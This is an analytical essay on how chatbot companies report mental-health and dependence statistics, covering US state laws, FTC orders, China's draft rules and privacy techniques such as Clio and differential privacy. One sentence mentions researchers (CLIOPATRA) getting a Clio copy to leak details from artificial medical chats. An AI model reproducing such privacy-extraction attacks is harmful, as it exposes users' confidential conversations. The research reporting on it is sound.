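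Some of the most relevant findings were never meant for the public. In November 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked documents in which Facebook's researchers estimated that about one in eight users had a problem with their use that affected things such as sleep, work or relationships. Facebook's published figure of 3.1% used a narrower definition. If the company had published both figures, readers could have weighed them for themselves.

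Leaks are a poor substitute for regular publication, because whoever leaks or reports the material chooses what to highlight. An internal slide about Instagram became famous in September 2021 for the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues. The headline had omitted this denominator, as many official disclosures do. Facebook also said that on 11 other problems in the same survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

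Lawsuits have also revealed evidence about remedies. In October 2024, journalists at NPR and Kentucky Public Radio read passages that Kentucky had tried to redact in its complaint against TikTok. The passages described a test in which TikTok's screen-time tool reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok said the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context. Still, the small reduction supports the Commission's later view that such tools are easy to dismiss, and TikTok had never publicly reported the result.

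Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe an experiment that tested whether using Facebook affects mental health. According to the plaintiffs, Meta found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, then ended the project without publishing the results. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. That may be right, since people who know they have given up Facebook may report the improvement they expect. If Meta had published the design and results, other researchers could have judged the flaw and run a better version.

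## What chatbot laws already require companies to report

California, Oregon and Washington have each passed a law that makes companies disclose how many times a year their chatbots refer users to a crisis service. None of the three laws requires figures on time spent, escalation or dependence.

### The yearly count of referrals

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. From 1 July 2027, it requires companies that offer companion chatbots in the state to report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's health department. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the company's protocols for responding to suicidal users and for keeping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or acts with them. Reports may not include personal information,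 and the office must post data from them online.

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets this law beside the two that take effect on 1 January 2027:

| | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the count appears | In a report to the state, which posts the data | In a report on a public website, by 31 December each year | On the company's website and in its app |
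| What should lead to a referral | Suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders |

A company could therefore report more referrals for the same chatbot in Washington than in California simply because Washington's count includes eating disorders. Oregon's count is likely to be old when it appears, because each report covers the previous calendar year. Under a literal reading, the report due by the end of 2027 covers 2026, before the law takes effect.

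SB 243 leaves a bigger gap, because it doesn't specify whether a company should count only referrals to Californians. One company could report its worldwide total and another its Californian total, and readers might not know which was which. The report also "shall include only the information listed", so a company that wanted to add its number of users would have to publish that figure elsewhere.

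SB 243 doesn't require anyone to check the count. It lets people sue over violations, but only if they have suffered an injury, and few people could show that a wrong number in a yearly report had injured them.

### Which assistants the laws cover

Character.AI and Replika are clearly companion chatbots, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are harder to classify. California's definition covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. A coding tool may fit that exclusion, but an assistant that helps people with both spreadsheets and breakups probably doesn't.

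TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the definition still included general-purpose models, and asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a social need. The legislature's intention is also unclear. The California Legislature (2025) analysis of the September version contrasts companion chatbots with "general-use models such as ChatGPT", but also cites a teenager's death involving ChatGPT as a reason for the bill.

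Washington's definition is similar but doesn't mention social needs. Gluck thinks the phrase may widen California's law, but it could equally narrow it by adding a condition that a chatbot has to meet.

Oregon's law is more likely to leave out general assistants. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. An assistant with a memory could easily do the first and third, but if it asks about feelings only when the user brings them up, its maker can argue that the law doesn't apply.

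This matters because far more people use general assistants than companion apps. If OpenAI decided that ChatGPT fell outside a state's definition, it would publish no count there, even though it estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### Why the count says little

Suppose a service has one million users in a year. Of these, 2.5% mention suicidal thoughts, the detector catches 40% of them, and each person it catches gets one referral. The company reports 10,000 referrals. The next year it reports 20,000, and any of these changes could be the reason:

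| | Users | Share who mention suicidal thoughts | Share of those detected | Referrals per detected user | Referrals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 40% | 1 | 10,000 |
| More users | 2,000,000 | 2.5% | 40% | 1 | 20,000 |
| More sensitive detector | 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 80% | 1 | 20,000 |
| More distress | 1,000,000 | 5% | 40% | 1 | 20,000 |
| More referrals for the same people | 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 40% | 2 | 20,000 |

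The count is the same whether the detector became more sensitive or more users were in distress. The first would be an improvement, because 10,000 more people in trouble saw a helpline number, but the second would be bad news. The count can also stay at 10,000 while things get worse, if the share of users in distress doubles and the detector catches only 20% of them. False alarms, which can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare, could hide any of these changes.

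Dividing referrals by the number of users would rule out user growth as the explanation for an increase, and counting the different people who received a referral would show whether the same people were referred repeatedly. To tell whether referrals rose because of more distress or a better detector, the company would have to run the old and new detectors on the same conversations. SB 243 requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but not to report the results.

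The count is even less related to dependence. It can leave out people who can't get through a working day without an assistant, since they may never mention suicide, and it can include people who mentioned suicide but used the assistant only once.

### The counts that California dropped

Earlier drafts of SB 243 required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself. In spring 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, companies would have sent both figures to the state's Department of Health Care Services. By July, the bill directed them to the Office of Suicide Prevention instead and also required regular independent audits with a public summary.

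The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion Chatbots* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 15 July, warned that the two counts might violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff thought a court might object, as in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, to making companies identify and count what users said about suicide. But they also said the counts might survive, because the requirement was narrower than the one in *X Corp.*, it didn't concern political opinions, and preventing suicide is a compelling government interest. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, was still willing to narrow the report.

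The amendments of 4 September 2025 replaced both counts with the number of referrals and removed the audits. According to a later California Legislature analysis, the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow the requirements". The constitutional warning probably influenced the new wording, since a company that counts referrals is counting its own messages. Industry pressure may also have contributed. TechNet and its allies had argued that the reports and audits would cost makers of general-purpose models a lot without reducing risk much.

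The legal gain may be small, because a company still has to recognize suicidal thoughts before it can send a referral. The new count therefore depends on the same judgment as the old one.

The loss of information is larger because readers cannot estimate the referral rate without counts of both detections and referrals. If only referrals are reported, a company that ignores people in crisis reports a low number and may look safe.

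The number of times a chatbot itself brought up suicide would have been the only required figure about the chatbot's own behavior. The count would have needed a careful definition, because a counselor may properly ask a distressed person about suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot that did the same would have added to the count. A company could have reported such questions separately from replies that encouraged suicide.

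By September the bill had also lost its only rule against compulsive use. The July version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that this rule restricted speech, and that chatbot addiction wasn't clearly serious enough to justify doing so for all adults. The bill never required better figures on dependence, which would have helped to answer that argument.

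According to a press release from California Senator Padilla's office, the yearly reports should help give "a more complete picture" of how chatbots affect mental health. The referral count can't do that, because it doesn't show who used the chatbot more, who felt worse, or whether the heavier use came before the distress.

### What California added in 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws in September 2026 to protect children from the risks of social media and chatbots, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The main one for chatbots is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The Senate shelved a nearly identical Assembly bill, AB 2023, on 30 August at Padilla's request, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

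SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it is just as unclear which general assistants it covers. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces along with earlier versions, sets these defaults for users under 18 from 1 July 2027:

- no more than one hour in a single continuous session;
- no more than two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots;
- no push notifications;
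- no memory that carries over from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.

Only a parent can change them. The law also forbids companies from letting a chatbot discourage a child from taking breaks, suggest that the child needs to return often, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support.

To enforce the time limits, companies will have to measure children's sessions and daily minutes, but the law doesn't define a continuous session. If a child chats for 55 minutes, stops for five and chats for another 55, one company might cut the child off at the one-hour mark while another counts two permitted sessions. Gluck found the same ambiguity in SB 243, which required break reminders for minors every three hours during "continuing" use but didn't specify how long a pause would restart the three hours.

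The limits will also change what usage statistics mean. If most children keep the defaults, the 99th percentile of daily use will be close to two hours, whether the heaviest users would otherwise have spent two and a quarter hours or six. It would be more informative to know how many children reach the limit on most days, how many parents raise it, and how many children turn to adult accounts or another company's chatbot, but SB 1119 doesn't require companies to report any of these figures.

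Researchers could still compare Californian teenagers' sleep and friendships before and after the change in July 2027 with those of similar teenagers in states without such limits. The comparison would provide weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but unlike most studies of heavy use, it wouldn't depend on who chose to cut back.

The law also requires companies to assess and document the risks to children, including severe psychological harm, before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. As with the EU's risk assessments, the law doesn't list any usage statistics that a company must examine.

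Independent auditors must check compliance by 1 January 2029 or before a chatbot's public release, whichever is later, and every two years after that. They must describe the company's protective measures and the tests of whether those measures work, so a report could include an experiment showing whether usage reminders reduce late-night use. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

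Few people will see the full audits. The company sends a summary to the state's attorney general and posts a "high-level" summary on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have sent every full report to the attorney general, who would have published a report on the audits each year, starting in 2028. The legislature removed both provisions. Under the final law, the attorney general might not learn that a company's usage reminders had failed unless the summary mentions it.

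The risk assessments could also conflict with the free-speech rulings against earlier Californian laws. The same legislature passed AB 2246, a new version of the state's children's design code. The new version leaves out the impact assessments that the Ninth Circuit had found unconstitutional, according to *California Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, updated in October. SB 1119 doesn't require companies to send their risk assessments to the state, which may make the assessments easier to defend.

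### The report on conversation pauses

Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988 in February 2026. The bill would have brought back the count of detected cases and added information about what happened next. Its first version would have required a chatbot to stop responding for 20 minutes if a user kept saying they intended to harm themselves or others. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) reproduces the April version, under which a second such statement within 72 hours would pause the conversation until a person at the company reviewed it.

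Starting in 2028, the bill would have required companies to report each year all the "credible crisis expressions" they detected, the length and conditions of each pause, and any action they took in response. Because people would have reviewed the flagged statements, companies could also have calculated what share were false alarms. The bill didn't require them to report that share, which is one of the figures needed to correct a published rate.

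Like curt refusals, the pauses might have lowered the count, because a user who knows that a second mention of suicide will end the conversation may not mention it again.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), objected that human review and reporting could threaten the privacy of people discussing sensitive subjects. It also said the definition of a crisis might include harmless statements. The privacy objection is stronger against the review than the report, because a stranger who reads a suicidal person's messages intrudes even if the purpose is to help, while a yearly total needn't expose anyone.

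The California Assembly Health Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) points out that state law allows the health department to have an Office of Suicide Prevention but doesn't require it to. If the department closed the office, companies would have nowhere to send their reports, including those required by SB 243.

AB 1988 passed the Assembly but got no Senate hearing. Pellerin had the last scheduled hearing canceled on 26 June. The bill appears to have died when the session ended on 31 August, and it is not among the signed bills in Frankfurt Kurnit's summary.

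### Other states and Congress

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states that enacted companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. All twelve require reminders that the user is talking to an AI and a protocol for suicidal users. Many also restrict what chatbots may do with minors. The overview omits reporting duties, including Oregon's, so it doesn't show whether another state requires companies to report data on time spent or dependence.

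The best-known chatbot bill in Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to check users' ages, but not to report usage.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, already has the power to demand information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used that power to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide data.

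The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they test and monitor chatbots for harmful effects before and after release, and how they limit those effects, especially on children. It also asked how they use what people tell the chatbots. The answers could include internal research on compulsive use, similar to the studies that Facebook didn't publish.

By the end of 2025 the FTC had published a template of the orders but none of the companies' answers. Its similar study of social media and video services took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029. The FTC is not allowed to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so the report might not include each company's figures.

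### China's draft rules

China's internet regulator came closer to requiring data on usage time and dependence. In December 2025 it published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, step in when they found signs of addiction, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

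The draft would also require a service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users to carry out a safety assessment and submit it to the provincial authorities. The assessment would cover the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider identifies and handles people at high risk. A regulator could then compare time spent on the service with signs of risk, which no American state can do with a count of referrals.

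But the draft did not require providers to publish these assessments. It also set no common test for dependence, so two providers with similar users could report very different numbers of dependent people. And a provider that assesses every user's emotions has to analyze many private conversations, including those of people who are in no trouble.

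## Privacy limits on usage statistics

A count of users who talk about suicide after midnight, broken down by age and county, might identify some of them, while a median usage time of 20 minutes a day would not. To produce that count, a company also has to analyze what those users wrote.

Someone may recognize a person in a published table. If the table shows one flagged user aged 13 to 17 in a small county, a mother who knows that her son talks to an assistant at night may guess, rightly or wrongly, that he is that user.

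Records that a company gives to a regulator or researcher may leak or be used for a new purpose. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, had shared anonymized conversation data with Loris.ai, a company it had founded to make customer service software. The charity ended the arrangement within days.

Collecting a statistic may also invade users' privacy, even if the company never shares it. To count the users who show signs of psychosis, the company has to screen everyone, including people who only asked for a recipe and never agreed to a psychiatric test. Statistics on minutes of use, night-time use and number of sessions avoid this problem because they need only time stamps.

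### Minimum group sizes

The simplest protection is to publish no figure that covers fewer than, say, 50 people, but this hides small places and groups. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning or intent, a county would need about 33,000 weekly users before the classifier flagged 50 of them in an average week, so most rural counties would never appear in the table.

Readers can also work out some hidden figures by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must be in the hidden "high" category. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. A company can prevent such subtraction by hiding a second figure, but this leaves another gap in the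 table.

### Analysis without human readers

A company can also keep its own staff from reading the chats. In OpenAI's project with the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers automatically and stored only category labels for the study, such as whether a conversation suggested loneliness. But this meant nobody could check the labels against the conversations, and the researchers had validated each classifier only on a small set of internal examples.

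Labels answer only the questions that researchers thought of beforehand. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to find out what people talk about without having staff read the chats. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes these steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details.
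2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that contains private information.

Staff see only each cluster's description and count. One cluster in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, for example, covered people who kept asking for romantic messages to send word for word.

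Sharma and colleagues noticed that some of the descriptions did not match the conversations behind them. Anthropic also warns researchers that the descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, and that the model will report a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one. A researcher who asked how each user depends on Claude would therefore find dependence in every case, unless the question allowed the answer "not at all".

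Anthropic had outsiders test the privacy protections before it published data from a pilot with external researchers in August 2026. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a local copy of Clio to reveal details from artificial medical chats, and they doubt that Anthropic's audit rules out such leaks. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical.

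### Secure rooms

A secure room is a locked-down computer system, sometimes in an actual room, where approved researchers can analyze individual records but cannot copy them. Staff check every table before releasing it. National statistics offices have long shared census and tax records this way. Researchers can inspect odd cases and catch mistakes, which they cannot do with ready-made totals. But the checks take time and money, and the arrangement still depends on trusting the people with access.

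Anthropic's pilot was more restrictive. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions, and Anthropic ran each set on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only clusters and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude, but it could not block findings for being unwelcome.

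Anthropic found the pilot slow and demanding. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read those conversations. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had distorted the results. A study of dependence would need even more careful wording, since a habit is hard to distinguish from a problem.

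### Differential privacy

Minimum sizes and redaction depend on guessing what an outsider might already know. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead, by adding random noise to the results. The guarantee compares two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes a certain person. For any set of possible results S,

P(result in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the person)

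and the same holds the other way round. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including the person can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. Someone who reads the published figure therefore learns almost nothing about whether that person is in the data.

If each user adds at most one to a count, the company can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. For an ε of 0.1 the scale is 10, and the standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14. The noise is the same size whatever the count:

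| True count of flagged users | Typical noise | Noise as a share of the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200,000 worldwide | ±14 | 0.001% |
| 1,200 in a city | ±14 | 1.2% |
| 12 in one county | ±14 | 118% |

The noise would be too small to notice in the worldwide figure. But the published number for the county would be below zero about 15% of the time and above 24 another 15% of the time.

Regular publication weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up. A company that published the count every week at ε = 0.1 would reach a total of 5.2 in a year, and one person's presence could then make a series of results up to 181 times as likely. To keep the yearly total at 0.1, the company would have to divide it among the 52 weeks, which would raise the typical noise in each count to about ±735. That is 0.06% of a worldwide count of 1.2 million, so the weekly worldwide series would remain accurate,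 but weekly figures for cities would be too noisy to be useful.

Heavy users cause a different problem. If one person can send 1,000 messages in a week, leaving that person out can change a message total by 1,000, so the typical noise has to be ±14,000. The company could count no more than 100 messages per person and cut the noise to ±1,400, but it would then undercount messages from the people researchers most want to study. It would be better to count the users who spend more than, say, seven hours a week with the assistant, since each person adds at most one to that count. The escalation rate and the table of movements between levels of use can also be based on counts of users.

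Researchers have extended differential privacy from counts to descriptions of what people discuss. *Urania* (2025) presents a Google system that, like Clio, groups and summarizes chatbot conversations. The system extracts keywords from each conversation and applies differential privacy when grouping conversations and when selecting keywords, so the privacy guarantee does not depend on a model leaving out private details.

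*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used the system on 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. It kept the total ε to 0.04 or less and could still describe about 800 clusters, from red carpet outfits to floor plans. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used for different purposes.

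The guarantee protects a single conversation, not a single user. For someone with 25 such conversations, the effective ε could be as high as 25 × 0.04 = 1, which allows a result to become 2.7 times as likely. For someone with 250, it could be 10, which is practically no protection. Protecting only single conversations may be acceptable for a study of image editing, but a study of dependence would have to protect each user as a whole, because the heaviest users have the most conversations and perhaps the most to hide.

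### Following one person over time

Dependence on an AI assistant shows up as a pattern over weeks or months. If a man asks an assistant forty times a day whether he locked his door, each conversation read alone seems to contain an ordinary question. Yet Sharma and colleagues, who had access to Anthropic's data, report that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Anthropic tells users that its analysis tool, Clio, never analyzes the behavior of a specific individual. Each Clio study also draws a new random sample, so nobody can follow a user from one study to the next.

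This caution is reasonable because linking a person's records makes the person easier to identify. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a number that was the same for all of that user's searches. New York Times reporters found a 62-year-old widow in Georgia by reading her searches together, though few of them would have identified her on their own.

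A company can link records internally without publishing them or having anyone read them. Phang and colleagues attached their labels to internal user numbers, which let them follow the same heavy users for three months. A company could delete the chats on its usual schedule and keep only, for instance, that a user had nine conversations in March and that a classifier labeled two as lonely.

The labels reveal less than the chats but are still sensitive. They may also be wrong, and once the chats are deleted, nobody can correct the labels or run a new classifier on the same conversations for comparison.

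Time-based statistics don't need labels. A year of weekly minutes is 52 numbers per user. The company could calculate from these whether each person's use escalated, publish only the number of people whose use did, and then delete the individual results.

Microsoft has shown that a company can follow users in this way. Hicke and Tomlinson tracked Copilot users by anonymous codes, after software had removed details such as email addresses, and reported only figures that covered more than 200 people. When they repeated the analysis on WildChat, they had to treat each scrambled internet address as a person, a method they consider far less reliable. Outsiders with public data therefore can't easily do this work.

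Anthropic says it would reassess the privacy risks if it ever supported studies that follow users over time, so the conflict between privacy and such studies is partly a matter of company policy.

Another way is to recruit a panel of users who agree to let the company link their usage records to regular surveys about sleep, work and friendships. This is the only one of these arrangements that shows how users' lives are going. Anthropic already tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with summaries of their Claude use and compare their answers across several interviews.

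Many people will decline or drop out. In the survey from which Nguyen and colleagues got their chats, 167 of 303 companion-app users (55%) agreed to donate data, and 130 provided usable transcripts. In Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, 37% of participants were still taking part after a year. If 55% of people agree and 37% of those remain after a year, a company has to ask about 4,900 people to end up with 1,000.

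As with the British gambling surveys, people who join a data-sharing panel may differ from those who don't. More people might agree to share how long they use an assistant than what they say to it, so a panel that collected only time stamps could be larger and more representative.

### What the law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data, including data about mental health. A company needs a legal basis to process any personal data. For ordinary usage statistics, it can often rely on its "legitimate interests", provided that users' rights do not outweigh them. To process health data, it must also qualify for one of the exceptions listed in the GDPR. The most relevant are a person's explicit consent and an EU or national law that permits the processing for public health, research or statistics.

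A label such as "possible psychosis" probably counts as health data, even though it is only a guess. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even if a customer might be buying for someone else. When Facebook expanded its software for detecting suicidal posts in November 2017, it left out the EU because of its privacy rules.

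In Europe, a company that voluntarily publishes its rate of suicidal conversations has a less certain legal basis than one that publishes minutes of use. A law that required this disclosure and set out safeguards would give the company a firmer legal basis for calculating the rate.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. According to Anthropic's appendix, draft European guidelines set three tests for anonymity: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. A worldwide count easily passes all three, but a file of labels for each user fails the first, even if codes replace names. Researchers who receive such a file under the EU's rules on data access will therefore usually be handling personal data.

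HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, mainly covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. It generally doesn't protect what someone tells a consumer chatbot. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, goes much further, covering mental-health information that a company infers with an algorithm from data unrelated to health.

The Washington law requires a company to get consent before collecting such data, unless it needs the data to provide a service the person asked for. Selling the data requires a separate signed authorization, and users can sue over violations. A company could argue that detecting suicidal thoughts is part of providing a safe service, especially since Washington's chatbot law will require it to respond to them. That argument is weaker for keeping a dependence score for every user. The act exempts public-interest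 research that an independent ethics board has approved and supervises, so such a study would be legally safer than an internal project without that approval.

### Two cautionary cases

A court can force a company to share records that it promised to keep private. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. This requirement stopped applying to new chats in September.

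In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations suing it a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Wang replied that removing those details and restricting access by court order protected users well enough. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

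The restrictions make the sample unlikely to become public. But removing names and addresses may not hide a person who describes an unusual job, a small town and a recent divorce in one conversation. A dependence label would add another risk, because a lawyer in a custody dispute might ask for one parent's score.

When a company fails, its records can also pass to a new owner. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Hong reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Fortune, 2026) that the company planned to sell its platform along with the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The opening bid of $10 million came from a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it, and the agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. Brinsa writes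 in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the deal depends on a court order that would transfer the chats without asking users again.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the plan to sell Character.AI users' data in bankruptcy. They argued that state law bars the sale of users' personal information, and asked the court at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had the right to collect the data. Jones quotes a Character.AI "therapist" that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

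According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the judge let the bid open the auction on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors. The auction was due on 1 December, but the article, dated 2 December, still described the company as poised to sell.

The package also includes the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. A company that labels users to publish a rate of dependence creates the same kind of asset. To limit the danger, it could delete each label as soon as it has calculated the totals that need it, and a law that requires the statistic could also forbid selling the labels.

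### Whether monitoring drives people away

Some people confide in a chatbot because they think nobody else will find out. If they learn that the company screens their messages for signs of suicidal thoughts, they may stop mentioning those thoughts, and may lose the one place where they talked about them.

There is evidence for such an effect in other settings. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics had fallen sharply after the June 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. But those readers feared the government, and looking up a subject is different from asking an AI assistant for help.

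A 1997 trial by Carol Ford and colleagues is closer to the case of a chatbot. They randomly assigned 562 Californian high school students to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's visit, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. Of the students who heard either promise, 47% were willing to disclose sensitive matters such as mental health or drug use, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The share willing to return to the doctor was 72% with complete confidentiality, 62% with exceptions and 53% when the doctor did not mention it.

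The students were responding to an imaginary visit to a doctor, not using a chatbot, but the results suggest that exceptions put some people off and that explaining them openly is better than leaving people to guess. Users probably care more about what the company does when it detects a crisis than about whether it includes them in its statistics. A teenager may not mind being counted in a worldwide total but may keep quiet if the company could alert a parent. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

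If monitoring does keep people from talking about a crisis, the published rate of crisis signals will fall even though just as many people are in crisis. Curt refusals would have the same effect.

A company could show randomly chosen groups of users different explanations of how it monitors chats and what it does when it detects a crisis, then compare how often each group writes about a crisis. A lower rate in one group would mean that the explanation it saw had made people less willing to write about one.

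## Combining the statistics: a disclosure that could tell the two apart

A programmer with a deadline and a man who can't stop talking to an assistant may both use it for ten hours a day. To tell them apart, it helps to know whether each person's use has climbed over the past six months, and whether each keeps going past a daily limit they set. A deadline could easily explain one of these signs, but it is less likely to explain all of them in the same person for half a year.

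Separate totals don't show how often the signs occur together. Suppose a company with 10,000 users reports 1,000 heavy users, 600 people whose use has escalated and 800 who override their limits. Anywhere from zero to 600 people could show all three signs. Only the company can count them, because only it knows which signs belong to the same account.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a service has 10,000 users, and 300 of them have been harmed by relying on it. One rule flags everyone who uses the assistant for more than seven hours a week. A stricter rule flags only those heavy users whose use has at least doubled and stayed at that level, and who exceed their own daily limit on at least half the days in a month.

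| | Time only | Time, rising use and overridden limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users flagged | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmed users among them | 150 | 120 |
| Share of flagged users who are harmed | 15% | 60% |
| Share of all harmed users caught | 50% | 40% |
| Unharmed users flagged | 850 | 80 |

Of the 150 harmed heavy users, 120 (80%) meet the extra conditions, compared with only 80 of the 850 unharmed ones (9.4%). If both groups met the conditions equally often, the share of harmed users among those selected would stay at 15% however many conditions the company added. The gain therefore depends on the two groups behaving differently, and somebody has to measure that difference.

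The stricter rule misses 180 of the 300 harmed users. Thirty of them are heavy users, such as someone who already spent all day with the assistant and can't double that, or someone who never set a limit. The other 150 use it for less than seven hours a week. They might include the teenager who talks to it for twenty minutes a day and has dropped their friends. Adding conditions to a time threshold can't catch these lighter users, because each condition only removes people from the list. The company would need a separate rule with no minimum time, such as one that counts people who have deleted their account and returned three times.

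The stricter rule is much better for following a trend. If the number of harmed users doubled to 600 and both rules kept the same error rates, the time rule would flag about 1,124 people, a rise of 12%, while the stricter rule would flag about 318, a rise of 59%.

Even so, 80 people would be on the list by mistake. This would do them no direct harm if the company only published a total, but it would if the company restricted their accounts. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic response.

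### Whether combinations carry more information

The evidence for combining signs is still indirect. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults a year after a five-week experiment with AI assistants. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). People's motives for using AI, measured a year earlier, also predicted problematic use, even among people who used it equally often. Frequency still mattered among people with similar motives, so each measure seems to add information that the other lacks.

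The 0.69 is probably inflated. Participants reported both things in the same survey, and the problematic-use scale itself covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of that scale, so the study mostly compares people with few signs of a problem and people with almost none. Suh and colleagues say companies could infer both purpose and frequency from logs, but had no logs to test this.

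In the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, people's initial engagement did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The two were linked indirectly, through engagement that lasted, and the link was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. This weakly supports counting a sign only if it persists.

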